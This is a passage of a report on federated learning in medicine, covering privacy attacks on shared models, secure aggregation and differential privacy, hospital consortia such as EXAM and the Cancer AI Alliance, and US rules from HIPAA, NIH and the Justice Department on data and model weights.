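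The attacker in this test had the patients' original MRI and CT scans, so the result is an upper bound. Someone with a person's brain scans already knows a good deal about them, but *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that successful membership inference can still reveal where the person received care.

### Clinical text and patient tables

Text can leak much more if the aggregator is dishonest. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) had six simulated sites train a small language model on radiology reports and discharge summaries. Before sending out the model, the aggregator secretly added a layer that sorts the pieces of text so that the gradients of most pieces end up in separate slots. The division from the readmission example then works again, even in large batches.

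The attacker recovered 31 to 44% of the text sequences exactly. Each sequence was 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and a typical report fills 5 to 40 sequences. An attacker would therefore get many exact fragments, but not necessarily a complete report. Larger batches reduced the recovery rate only a little. In one set of tests on discharge summaries, it fell from 42% with 64 sequences per batch to 37% with 256.

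Parampottupadam and colleagues call these figures a worst case, since the sites used no defences and did not inspect the model. The extra layer made the model about 1.4% larger, so a site that compared it with a published version would have noticed the difference. The system of signed programs that Kotevska and colleagues favour could prevent this attack, provided it covers the model's design as well as the code.

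Tables are exposed in another way. Many predictions from tabular data use decision trees, which sort patients by a series of questions such as "older than 67?". Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues (2025), in *TimberStrike*, attacked federated trees from the position of a participating site that followed the rules and only read what it received. The attack has two stages:

1. The first tree from another site reveals how many patients that site has and how many had the outcome in question. The thresholds in its questions give a first draft of the patients' values.
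2. Each later tree narrows the range in which those values can lie.

On a public stroke dataset, the attack reconstructed at least 73% of the target's data across all variables, and up to 96% across the most important ones. It worked on five implementations, including those in widely used federated learning software. This is closer to IMY's concern than the image experiments are, because the attacker is a fellow hospital and the records are tables. The recovered rows contain no names, so an attacker would still have to work out who the patients are.

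### What secure aggregation hides

Raggio and colleagues repeated their membership attack with secure aggregation. The scores fell from above 0.9 to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres, and the synthetic CT scans were as good as before. The paper describes these scores as close to random, which is doubtful for 0.23, because an attacker who knew to reverse its guesses would score 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so its score may be due to chance, but it does not prove that the membership signal had gone.

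Secure aggregation added no measurable computing or communication at this scale, although the overhead grows with the number of sites. It also stops the aggregator from checking any one site's update for tampering.

More importantly, secure aggregation does not protect the finished model. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies which groups of patients a finished clinical model was trained on. A group might be the patients in a small study, those with a rare cancer subtype or those at one institution.

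The same work warns that logistic regression, the simple kind of model in the readmission example, is particularly vulnerable because in some settings an attacker can calculate a training record directly from the weights. IMY had suggested using a simpler model as one remedy. A model with fewer weights can memorise less patient data, but it is not necessarily safe.

### What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

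Differential privacy can also protect the finished model, because the site adds the noise during training. The site usually limits how far any one record can move the weights in a step, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit.

The guarantee compares two datasets, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that differ in one record. Let $M$ be the training procedure and $S$ any set of possible results. Training is differentially private with parameter $\epsilon$ (epsilon) if

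$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \, \Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$$

A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. At $\epsilon = 1$, one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, or about 2.7. If training without the 67-year-old's record has a 10% chance of producing a model that rates patients like her above 0.9, training with her record has at most about a 27% chance. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her record was in the data could become at most about 73% sure.

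The guarantee covers one record, but a patient may have several. If a woman's five admissions count as separate records, the factor for all five together can reach $e^5$, or about 148. Most practical versions also add a very small term, called delta, to the right-hand side of the formula.

In 2025 NIST invited outsiders to attack federated models trained on genetic data. De Carvalho Bertoli (2026) reports the most successful membership attack on the models with little or no noise in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. Four sites had trained models to predict the seed colour of soybean plants. The attacker was an aggregator colluding with one of the sites. It could query each site's model and had to identify which site, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

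| Epsilon | Largest factor the guarantee allows | Records the attacker placed correctly | Accuracy of the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 53% | About 93% |
| 200 | About $10^{87}$ | 38% | 80–85% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 25% | 16–47% |

Random guessing would place about 26% of the records correctly. At an epsilon of 200 the formal privacy guarantee is worthless, but the noise made the attack much less successful. At an epsilon of 10 the attack was no better than guessing, but the model was barely usable when compared with guessing among the four seed colours, which is right a quarter of the time.

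The last two columns come from different training runs. The attacked models had made 100 passes through the data, which encourages memorisation, while de Carvalho Bertoli measured accuracy in a more ordinary federated set-up. Noise is also hard to use with soybean data, because each plant has 125,767 gene variants and each site had few plants.

On chest X-rays, noise can reduce performance much less. In *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022), two standard image networks trained without noise each reached an AUC of 0.94 at detecting whether an X-ray showed a medical finding. With noise at an epsilon of 6, one network still reached 0.94 while the other fell to 0.76. A hospital therefore has to measure the loss on its own model, because epsilon alone does not determine it.

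Di Gennaro and colleagues found that noise only partly blocked their attack on the stroke and diabetes trees and made the predictions much worse. Raggio and colleagues did not test noise, partly because errors at single points in a synthetic CT scan carry over into the radiation dose. Noise generally reduces accuracy most at small hospitals, because hiding one patient takes the same amount of noise at any hospital, and a small one has fewer patients to average it out.

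### Do the data never leave?

The records stay in the hospital, but some information about them leaves with every update and with the finished model. How much leaves depends on the federation's choices. If hospitals train on large batches, take many steps between updates and use secure aggregation, an aggregator that follows the rules is very unlikely to recover a patient's scan. Protection is much weaker for a site that sends updates from a handful of patients, shares decision trees with other hospitals or runs whatever model the aggregator sends.

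Federated learning still exposes much less than pooling would. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that someone who has only the model must mount an attack to learn anything about the training data, whereas someone who has the records can read them. That difference may satisfy a hospital that was only reluctant to share, but it leaves the question open where the law forbids any disclosure of patient data, because membership inference may still work on the finished model.

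The European Union's TechDispatch also advises controllers to tell people about the remaining risk. A hospital that follows this advice could tell patients that their records stay on its computers, that others receive a model trained on those records, and how well the model resisted the hospital's own attempts to recover records from it.

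## Hospital consortia: COVID-19, brain tumours and the Cancer AI Alliance

The two Swedish hospitals never trained their model on real patient data. Larger groups of hospitals have trained models together on such data since 2020, usually because each hospital had too few suitable patients and pooling records looked slow. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much accuracy they gained and what the law would have let them share anyway.

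### Predicting which COVID-19 patients will need oxygen

Early in the pandemic, emergency doctors had to judge which patients with COVID-19 symptoms could go home and which would soon need a ventilator. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built a model to help, but like most medical AI at the time, it was trained on a narrow range of patients. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth et al., 2021) describes how 20 institutions on four continents retrained the model together and named the result EXAM. The chipmaker NVIDIA organised the study.

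EXAM uses the patient's age and the first chest X-ray, blood tests and vital signs from the emergency department. It gives one score from 0 to 1 for the next 24 hours and another for the next 72. In the training data, 0 meant that the patient breathed room air, 0.25 and 0.5 meant two levels of oxygen support, 0.75 meant a ventilator and 1 meant death. The sites contributed 16,148 cases, and each held back a fifth of its own for testing. Training took 200 rounds. In each round, every site trained on its data once, and the usual weighted average combined the sites' model updates.

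The study measured accuracy with the AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a patient who needed more support above one who needed less. For the 24-hour prediction, models that each site trained alone averaged 0.795 on that site's test patients, while EXAM averaged 0.920. The local models averaged only 0.667 on other sites' patients.

EXAM did better than the local model at all 18 sites where the comparison was possible, but the gains varied widely. The weakest local model scored 0.542, barely better than chance, while EXAM scored 0.875 at that site. Another site's local model already scored 0.892, and EXAM improved on it by only 0.01. Some of these figures are based on very few patients. One hospital's test set had 20 people, only two of whom had needed high-flow oxygen or more.

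A small hospital could also have used a larger hospital's model. Dayan and colleagues tested this at a site with few patients, using models that five Boston-area hospitals had each trained on more data. In predicting who would need a ventilator or die within 72 hours, those models averaged 0.875, the site's own model scored 0.874, and EXAM scored 0.970. EXAM's lead over the larger hospitals' models is better evidence for federated learning than its lead over local models, because a large neural network trained on a few hundred patients is easy to outperform.

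The team then tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in training it. At the largest, EXAM flagged 95% of the patients who went on a ventilator or died within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88% of the others. The three hospitals share an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so they were probably an easier test than a hospital abroad would have been.

The participants wanted to work quickly and avoid the usual disputes over privacy and data ownership. NVIDIA and its partners recruited the institutions between March and May 2020, ran 140 federated training experiments between August and October, and published the model at the end of October. With federated learning, the sites did not have to send records to a central repository, but each still had to go through its own ethics review. Most of the review boards waived the requirement for patients'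 consent.

At most sites, Dayan and colleagues could not study why the model failed, because they had no access to the patients' records. They could do so only at the largest independent hospital, where they examined two patients the model had missed. Both had gaps in their records, and one also had a blurred X-ray. Early in the pandemic, many doctors gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the model may have learned a hospital's habits as well as its patients' needs. With pooled records, an analyst could have looked for such habits at each site.

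### Outlining brain tumours at 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain, but it is rare, at about 3 cases per 100,000 people. No single hospital sees enough patients to train a robust model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report on a federation that trained a model to outline these tumours on MRI scans. Surgeons need an outline of the tumour's core, and radiotherapists need one of its whole extent, including the swollen tissue around it.

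The study scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the region $A$ that the model marks and the region $B$ that experts have marked:

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the experts mark 1,000 points of a scan as tumour, the model marks 800, and 720 points are in both regions, the score is $2 \times 720 / 1800 = 0.80$, where 1 is a perfect match.

The study included 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but fewer took part in the federated training. The team first trained a starting model on 231 public cases from 16 of the sites. Another 49 hospitals then trained it further on their own patients, with the public cases included as one more participant. The last six hospitals, with 590 patients, only tested the result. The training sites also held back a fifth of their cases, so the final model was trained on about 4,600 patients.

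| Tumour region | Starting model's Dice score at the participating sites | Gain there | Gain at the six test-only hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing part (takes up contrast dye) | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The percentages are relative, so the 33% gain for the tumour core raises the score from 0.62 to about 0.82. The paper's abstract gives a 23% gain for the whole tumour, but the results section gives 16% on both groups of test patients. The gain in every row is over a model trained on a few hundred public cases, so it shows the benefit of more data but not that 71 sites were needed.

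Two further comparisons suggest that they were not. Midway through the project, the team had a model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, and more than doubling the data after that brought no significant improvement. Pati and colleagues point out that the midway model already differed from the experts' outlines by no more than experts differ from one another. The team also had the four largest hospitals each train the starting model on their own patients, then combined the four models' predictions. The result was not significantly worse than the full federation's model. These comparisons used only 154 test cases, so they could have missed a modest gain.

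Setting up the federation took a lot of work. Security officers at the hospitals interviewed the organisers and reviewed the source code. Each site had to find a technical lead and suitable computers, prepare its scans in a standard way and have experts draw or correct the tumour outlines to a common protocol. The organisers ran training sessions and answered many emails and calls. They expect this effort to remain "a huge roadblock" unless software takes over more of it.

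Checking the data was harder still. One hospital with 46 cases had drawn its outlines wrongly, and the organisers discovered this only after training, when the shared model scored badly there. The hospital was too small to visibly harm the model, but nobody knows how much better the model would have been without such errors.

The study's stated reasons for federating were privacy, data ownership, intellectual property, file size and laws such as HIPAA and the GDPR. Some data of the same kind could still be pooled. The starting model was trained on scans that hospitals had already made public, and the team gathered 332 of the 590 test cases in one place to make evaluation easier. Pooling data from every site seems to have been too laborious.

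### What the Cancer AI Alliance runs at each centre

The obstacle to centralising data is easier to identify in the Cancer AI Alliance, because its members have explained why they joined. Four US cancer centres announced the alliance in October 2024: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York (which had also taken part in EXAM) and the cancer centre and engineering school of Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed more than $40 million in funding, technology and expertise. The centres launched their shared platform on 1 October 2025.

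Each centre keeps its records behind its firewall, on its own computer system called an edge node. The records are tables rather than free text, and the centres have removed details that identify patients. According to Dana-Farber, the combined records cover more than a million people. A central component serves as the aggregator.

Eight pilot projects, two from each centre, are testing the platform. One, which Fred Hutch (2026) described in March, concerns cancer that has spread to the bones, as happens in up to half of patients with advanced disease. Early radiation can prevent fractures and spinal damage, but there are too many patients to treat them all, so doctors need to know who is at highest risk. Clemens Grassberger, who leads the project, will choose a model design using data from Fred Hutch's patients and then send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on about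 70% of its data, returns the weights and performance figures, and later tests the combined model on the remaining 30%.

The second Fred Hutch project uses an AI agent, Asta DataVoyager, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A researcher types a question in plain English, and the agent writes the analysis code, asks a statistician to review it, runs it at the centres and explains the combined answer. Two Fred Hutch researchers are checking the agent by doing the same analyses themselves on records of about 30,000 lung cancer patients.

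The platform gives no answer that covers fewer than five patients, according to the alliance's director, Brian Bot, in TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. This limit protects people with rare conditions from being identified through simple queries, but on its own it would not stop someone from asking about 20 patients, then about 19 of the same patients, and subtracting one answer from the other.

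The first result from all four centres was a graph comparing how long lung cancer patients survived on two drugs. The alliance showed it at a Seattle conference in October 2025. DataVoyager produced the comparison in seconds, and a Fred Hutch doctor estimated that traditional methods would have taken several months. However, the graph is a statistic calculated across sites, not a model trained across them. In March 2026, Grassberger was still hoping to have his model running within a few months. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* describes the goal of the pilots as proof of concept.

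### What HIPAA would have allowed

The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Its Privacy Rule allows hospitals to share patient data for research in several ways.

| Route | What a hospital may send | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Records stripped of 18 kinds of identifier, or records that an expert considers very unlikely to identify anyone | None under HIPAA once the records qualify |
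| Limited data set | Records without names, street addresses or record numbers, but with dates, towns and postcodes | A data use agreement, in which the recipient promises not to identify or contact the patients |
| Patient authorisation | What the patient's signed form covers | A form from each patient |
| Waiver | What the approved study needs | An ethics or privacy board finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the study is impracticable without the waiver and the data |

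The 18 identifiers include names, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all dates about the patient except the year. After removing them, the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Survival studies need the time between events, so researchers often prefer a limited data set, which keeps the dates.

The Privacy Rule governs a hospital's own use of records for research as well as their disclosure, so a hospital that trains a shared model on identifiable records still needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver. Federated learning avoids disclosing the records, but training on them is still a research use, much as it is under the GDPR.

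The alliance trains on de-identified data. If the records meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, the law would have let the four centres copy them into one database without asking patients or signing a data use agreement. It would not restrict the model updates either, since they come from data outside its scope. Other limits can still apply in the United States, including promises in patients' consent forms, state law and, for genetic data, separate federal rules. The Swedish hospitals were in a much worse legal position, because Swedish secrecy law might have covered their model weights.

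The centres could therefore probably have shared patient data legally, and their own explanations point to the work of arranging data sharing and the wish to keep control of the data. The public case for the alliance rested on confidentiality. But Jeff Leek, Fred Hutch's chief data officer, told staff in the centre's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) that learning about patients at Johns Hopkins meant creating a study, a data-sharing protocol and a material transfer agreement, and that each study between two centres could take a long time to set up. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer centers, Big Tech unite in AI push honored by Time*, he gave another reason for other hospitals' interest: "everybody gets to keep their data sovereign".

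Pooling also carries privacy risks that removing the 18 identifiers listed in the law may not eliminate. A record with a rare diagnosis, an unusual sequence of drugs and a survival time may still identify one person. Software can also reconstruct a face from a brain scan, and the tumour study had each hospital remove the skull and other non-brain tissue before training. A centre that shares a copy of its data cannot easily take it back, and a breach of the shared database would expose every centre's patients at once.

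Federated learning clearly helped with control, because the centres agreed to work together without giving up their records. It is less clear that it reduced paperwork. The alliance announced its plans in 2024 and took a year to build the platform, while staff negotiated legal arrangements and agreed on how to structure the data. Dana-Farber says this produced a single technical, legal and governance structure. Such a structure can replace a new set of agreements for each study, but that reduction comes from signing one lasting agreement, which the four centres could also have done for a pooled database. Individual projects on the platform still need protocols approved by an ethics board.

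A second US network has also moved slowly. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* describes a pilot with two hospitals, followed in 2025 by a test of the connections between the institute and three cancer centres. In 2026 the institute is funding four centres to adapt MedGemma, Google's openly available medical AI model, to match patients to clinical trials. The centres exchange only adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of the model, to avoid sending the whole model back and forth. The members have been working on two agreements, and their bylaws are still unfinished. Part of the difficulty is that research institutions may have different policies, systems and access requirements, as the institute's Umit Topaloglu notes.

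### When a larger federation improves accuracy

Other studies have measured much smaller gains than EXAM did. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer* (2026), Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. They compared its AUC with those of models trained on each country's data alone.

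| Model trained on | Danish test patients | Norwegian test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Denmark only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norway only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

The Danish registry gained nothing from the federation. Norway's own model did slightly better on Norwegian patients than the federated one, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improves generalisability because the federated model's scores in the two countries are closest together, but the gaps are too similar to support this. The gap is 0.014 for the federated model, 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one, and each score is uncertain by about 0.02 in either direction.

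A Brazilian study helps explain why EXAM gained so much more. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared three kinds of model using records of 17,022 COVID-19 patients from 21 hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by only 0.0018 for logistic regression, but by 0.06 for a small neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The large gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

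A logistic regression with 20 variables has only 21 parameters, and a few thousand patients are usually enough to estimate them well, so adding patients from other hospitals changes little. A neural network has far more parameters and keeps improving with more data, but even a large improvement may only make it as good as the simple model a hospital could have trained alone. Before joining a federation, a hospital should therefore compare the shared model with the best model it can build by itself, not only with a locally trained model of the same design.

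Rare diseases remain the strongest case for federated learning, because even the largest hospital has too few patients. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026), a study of anal cancer, argues that the number of such cases is growing. Doctors increasingly divide common cancers such as lung cancer by genetic profile and treat each subtype differently, which leaves researchers with small, scattered groups of patients. The benefit may be uneven, however. Boutros warns that federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in a model's accuracy, and a small hospital with unusual patients has little influence when the hospitals' models are averaged.

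### How few models have reached patients

Most published work on federated learning in medicine is still at the research stage. *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, a 2024 systematic review by Teo and colleagues, examined 612 studies published up to August 2023. Only 5.2% of them, about 32, applied federated learning in real life, and most of the others were proofs of concept.

Models trained across real hospitals are not necessarily used by doctors. When the EXAM study appeared, no regulator had approved its model, and the team restricted it to research. The hospitals planned to test it on new patients before any clinical use. The tumour study publicly released its models and called them "clinically deployable", which refers to potential rather than actual use. The Danish–Norwegian team says the main limitations of its work are that the model has not been used clinically or tested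 on patients from a third source.

Federated learning does little to help with the steps after training. A hospital needs the model to work on its own scanners and patients, needs software that gives the model current records, and has to know who is responsible for a wrong prediction. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), a follow-up to the tumour study, calls putting models into real use an open challenge, because they still lose accuracy at hospitals whose equipment and patients differ from those in training. Federated training can let a model learn from a wider range of hospitals, but a hospital outside the federation still has to test the model on its own patients.

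## United States genomic data rules that reach the trained model

The Cancer AI Alliance trains on records without names or other identifiers, and HIPAA does not restrict the sharing of such records. Genomic data come under stricter federal rules. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health began treating generative AI models trained on its restricted genomic data as a form of those data. The same year, the Justice Department brought in a rule under which giving someone a model can count as giving them the records it was trained on. A hospital that keeps its genomic data on site may still break either rule by sharing the model's weights.

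### Why removing names does not make a genome anonymous

Most medical records are still useful after a hospital removes the identifiers that HIPAA lists. A genome is much harder to de-identify, because researchers want to study the points where people's DNA differs, and a small number of those points is enough to single out one person.

Take a position where two versions of the DNA are equally common. A quarter of people have two copies of the first version, half have one of each, and a quarter have two copies of the second. Two strangers therefore have the same combination with probability

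$$0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375$$

For 30 such positions that people inherit independently, two strangers have a $0.375^{30}$ chance of matching at all of them, or about one in six trillion. The genetic tests researchers commonly use read hundreds of thousands of positions.

A genome without a name identifies someone only if there is something to match it with, such as a second DNA sample or a genealogy website. In 2013 Gymrek and colleagues worked out the surnames of some men in public research datasets by comparing markers on their Y chromosomes with genealogy records, since sons usually inherit both their surname and their Y chromosome from their father. AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, says the risk of re-identification depends on what other information an attacker can link to the data. That risk grows as more people put their DNA online. A person cannot change a leaked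 genome, and the leak also exposes their parents, siblings and children.

### How NIH controls access

NIH therefore has researchers strip identifying details from genomes before submitting them, and still restricts who may use them. Its best-known repository is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. Access works as follows:

1. A senior researcher and their institution apply for particular datasets and describe the project in one or two paragraphs, which NIH later publishes.
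2. An NIH committee decides on the request. The original participants' consent limits what it can approve, so some datasets may be available only for research on one disease.
3. The researcher and the staff they supervise become Approved Users for one year, for that project only.
4. At the end of the year they renew the approval or close the project. On closing it, they destroy the data and everything derived from them, apart from an encrypted minimum that they may keep to back up published results.

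Approved Users sign an agreement with NIH not to identify participants or produce images of their faces. They also may not share the data, or any "Data Derivatives", with anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission. A collaborator at another institution must apply separately, using the same project title and description. According to COGR, an association of US research universities, applicants have also had to attest since January 2025 that their computer systems meet a federal security standard.

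Data Derivatives include genomes in which software has filled in missing positions. The agreement also lets NIH designate other derivatives, and in 2025 NIH added AI models.

### The 2025 notice on generative models

On 28 March 2025 NIH published *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. It classified generative AI models that Approved Users develop with controlled-access data, including the models' weights, as Data Derivatives. Approved Users may still build such models if NIH has approved that use. But they may share a model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, so they must renew the project to continue using it. NIH also reminded them that pasting controlled-access data into a public chatbot breaks their data use agreement.

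NIH imposed the restriction because a generative model may memorise its training data and reveal them to anyone who has the model. In its May 2025 *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and asked which privacy technologies could prevent such leaks. It accepted comments until 16 July 2025 and has since published them, but the guidance it promised does not seem to have appeared, so the pause presumably still applies.

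The agreement covers only data that researchers obtained from an NIH repository, so a hospital that sequences its own patients does not need NIH's permission to share a model trained on their genomes. The notice also names only generative models, which include models that learn to complete DNA sequences but usually not those that estimate a person's risk of diabetes.

The weights of a basic genetic risk score are effect sizes, which measure how much each variant raises or lowers the risk. Geneticists routinely publish effect sizes, and research consortia have long combined them across groups of patients without moving any genomes. In December 2025 NIH listed them among "genomic summary results", which it may advise researchers to share without controls. A large neural network that predicts disease lies somewhere between a risk score and a generative model. The general definition of Data Derivatives,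 "data derived from controlled-access datasets", could be read to include the network's weights, but NIH has not settled the question.

Where the notice applies, federated learning offers no legal advantage. Every site that receives the shared model must be an Approved User, and so must an outside aggregator. But Approved Users working on the same project may already send each other the genomes. A group that is allowed to exchange weights may therefore pool the records instead, which is simpler and usually more accurate. Federated learning could still help if some sites add their own genomes that never went through NIH. The shared model would then contain information from both sources, and everyone would have to handle it under NIH's terms.

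The agreement also makes it hard to use the finished model in a clinic. NIH does not restrict commercial products based on knowledge gained in a project, but it limits the data and their derivatives to the approved research. A company could develop a drug against a gene the model identified, but it could not install the model in hospitals.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

NIH protects research participants, while the Justice Department's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, addresses national security. It took effect on 8 April 2025 as 28 CFR Part 202. Enforcement began on 8 July, after what Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* (2025) calls a 90-day safe harbour. CU Anschutz's guide for researchers, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, lists the six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau),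 Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to "covered persons", people and organisations with close ties to those countries, such as a company based in one of them.

The Department argues that these governments could use Americans' data for blackmail and espionage or to intimidate activists and journalists, and that AI makes this easier. It also sees a gap in existing law. For example, the committee that reviews foreign investments looks at one deal at a time and cannot stop a foreign government from buying data.

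The rule applies to human genome data on more than 100 Americans and to ordinary health data on more than 10,000. It applies even if the holder has removed the names or encrypted the files, so data de-identified under HIPAA is still covered.

*Covered data transaction* (2025) defines such a transaction as one that gives a country of concern or covered person access to the data and involves data brokerage or a vendor, employment or investment agreement. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to them or similar commercial deals. The rule bans brokerage of any bulk sensitive data with these countries. It usually permits the other three kinds of agreement if the US party follows set security requirements, but the Code of Federal Regulations bans them too for genomic data.

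In the rule's example about AI models, a US subsidiary of a foreign company trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce those data when prompted. The subsidiary licenses the chatbot worldwide, including to its parent, which is a covered person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the licence is prohibited brokerage even though it does not mention the training data, because the subsidiary "knew or should have known" that users could extract the data. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) therefore advises healthcare companies to examine every AI licence for this risk.

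Unlike NIH, the Justice Department does not classify weights as data. In its example, the outcome depends on whether someone can extract the training data from the model and whether the company should have known this. Published attacks therefore matter legally. A hospital that shares decision trees would find it harder to claim it did not know patient data could be recovered, now that Di Gennaro and colleagues have rebuilt most of a patient table from such trees.

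### A US hospital and a partner abroad

Suppose a hospital in Boston has sequenced 5,000 of its patients, and a partner abroad has sequenced 3,000. They want to train a generative model of normal DNA sequences so that doctors can spot unusual ones. Each site trains on its own genomes, and Boston runs the aggregator. The table shows how the US rules apply to Boston's data, assuming no federal funding.

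| | Partner in the Netherlands | Partner in China | If Boston also trains on genomes from an NIH repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Stay in Boston, so no limit | Stay in Boston, so no limit | Only Approved Users may hold them |
| Boston's updates | Go to Boston's own aggregator | Go to Boston's own aggregator | Go to Boston's own aggregator, under NIH's terms |
| Shared model in each round, and the finished model | May need a contract against passing the data on | May be prohibited | Only for Approved Users, who delete it when the project closes |

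Updates from Boston stay there in this arrangement, but with only two sites, the partner can work out Boston's update from the shared model. If the partner or a foreign company ran the aggregator, Boston would be sending its updates directly to that organisation.

Whether the Justice Department's rule applies to the shared model depends first on whether the partner could get American genomes out of it. Membership inference alone would probably not be enough. In the soybean experiment, the attacker already had the genetic records and learned only which site had trained on them. A model that can print long stretches of a patient's DNA would be much closer to the chatbot. Boston would need to attack its own model before the first exchange to find out which kind it had built, since the shared model crosses the border in every round.

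The rule must also cover the type of deal between the sites, and it does not list federated training as a type. In the Department's examples, two researchers who exchange genomic data for a joint paper, without payment, are not engaged in data brokerage, but a researcher who supplies the data in return for a grant from a Chinese university is. An unpaid academic federation looks more like the joint paper. A federation that a foreign company funds in return for the right to use the model looks more like the grant, and a contract for the partner to run the aggregator could be a vendor agreement.

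With a Dutch partner, Boston faces a much lighter requirement. If the arrangement is brokerage and gives the partner access to American genomes, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contract that bars the partner from passing the data on to a country of concern. The rule does not limit what comes into the United States. In one of its examples, a US business buying bulk genomic data from a European company needs no such contract because no foreigner gains access to anything. The rule therefore does not restrict the Dutch hospital's updates from entering the country, although European law applies to sending them.

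The Justice Department's rule exempts "information or informational materials", but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials* limits this to expressive works such as films and publications. It excludes technical and functional data, so the exemption very likely does not cover model weights. The rule also exempts work under a US government grant or contract, so an NIH-funded federation could fall outside it altogether. That federation would still have to follow NIH's terms, and in 2025 NIH barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories.

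US law bans Boston from pooling its own genomes with a Chinese partner in a commercial project. Federated learning avoids the ban only if the model's weights do not reveal the genomes, and Boston bears the risk that they do. With a Dutch partner, the obstacle is the cost of sharing the data lawfully, and US law may require only a contract clause. For NIH's genomes, only partners who qualify can get the model, and they can get the records too.

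### Objections and the agencies' reasons

Most public criticism of NIH concerns its wider plans. The draft policy of December 2025 would require controlled access for 11 types of human data in NIH-funded research, including genomes, proteins and images of the head, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the risk was very low. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools, called the draft a "tremendous burden" that would hamper the data sharing NIH has long encouraged. In *Response to Request for Information on Draft NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy* (2026), FASEB, a federation of biology societies, doubted that the plan was feasible and that the repositories had enough capacity. The security rule drew similar complaints as a proposal. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that its definitions of access and covered transactions were too broad when combined.

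AMIA's comments bear most directly on federated learning. AMIA (2026) asked NIH to judge risk by context instead of by type of data, to set rules for derived data and federated methods, and to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access systems. Reproducibility is difficult under the 2025 notice because other scientists can check a model that its makers had to delete only by gaining approval and training it again.

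The experiments on reconstruction attacks give some support to a rule based on risk, because the amount leaked varied enormously with the model and how the sites trained it. But NIH would have to judge the evidence for each model, and a model that resists current attacks may be vulnerable to later ones. NIH cannot recall a genome after a leak, and participants consented on the understanding that NIH would control who used their data. A temporary ban on sharing is therefore defensible, but less so the longer NIH takes to replace it.

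NIH already allows one arrangement, the imputation server, that lets outsiders benefit from restricted genomes without receiving the genomes or a model. The server fills gaps in a user's genetic data by comparing the data with a reference panel of complete genomes, which never leaves the server. The user uploads data and receives encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH does not currently let researchers build such servers from its controlled-access data. Its draft would allow this if the server resists known attacks, meets NIH's security standards, and is funded or run by NIH or another federal agency. Hospitals that wanted to host a shared model in the same way would have to persuade NIH to extend the arrangement from imputation to AI.

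## Drug companies that train together without revealing their compounds

Drug companies are also short of training data, but privacy law is rarely the reason when the data are chemical. A test of whether a compound blocks an enzyme in a dish produces data about a molecule, not a patient, so neither the GDPR nor HIPAA applies. Hogan Lovells' legal guide *AI and federated learning* presents federated learning in drug development as a way to comply with the GDPR, which makes sense for clinical trials and hospital records. The largest federations of drug companies, however, train on data about compounds and proteins, which the companies could lawfully pool but choose not to.

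### Why companies keep even failed compounds secret

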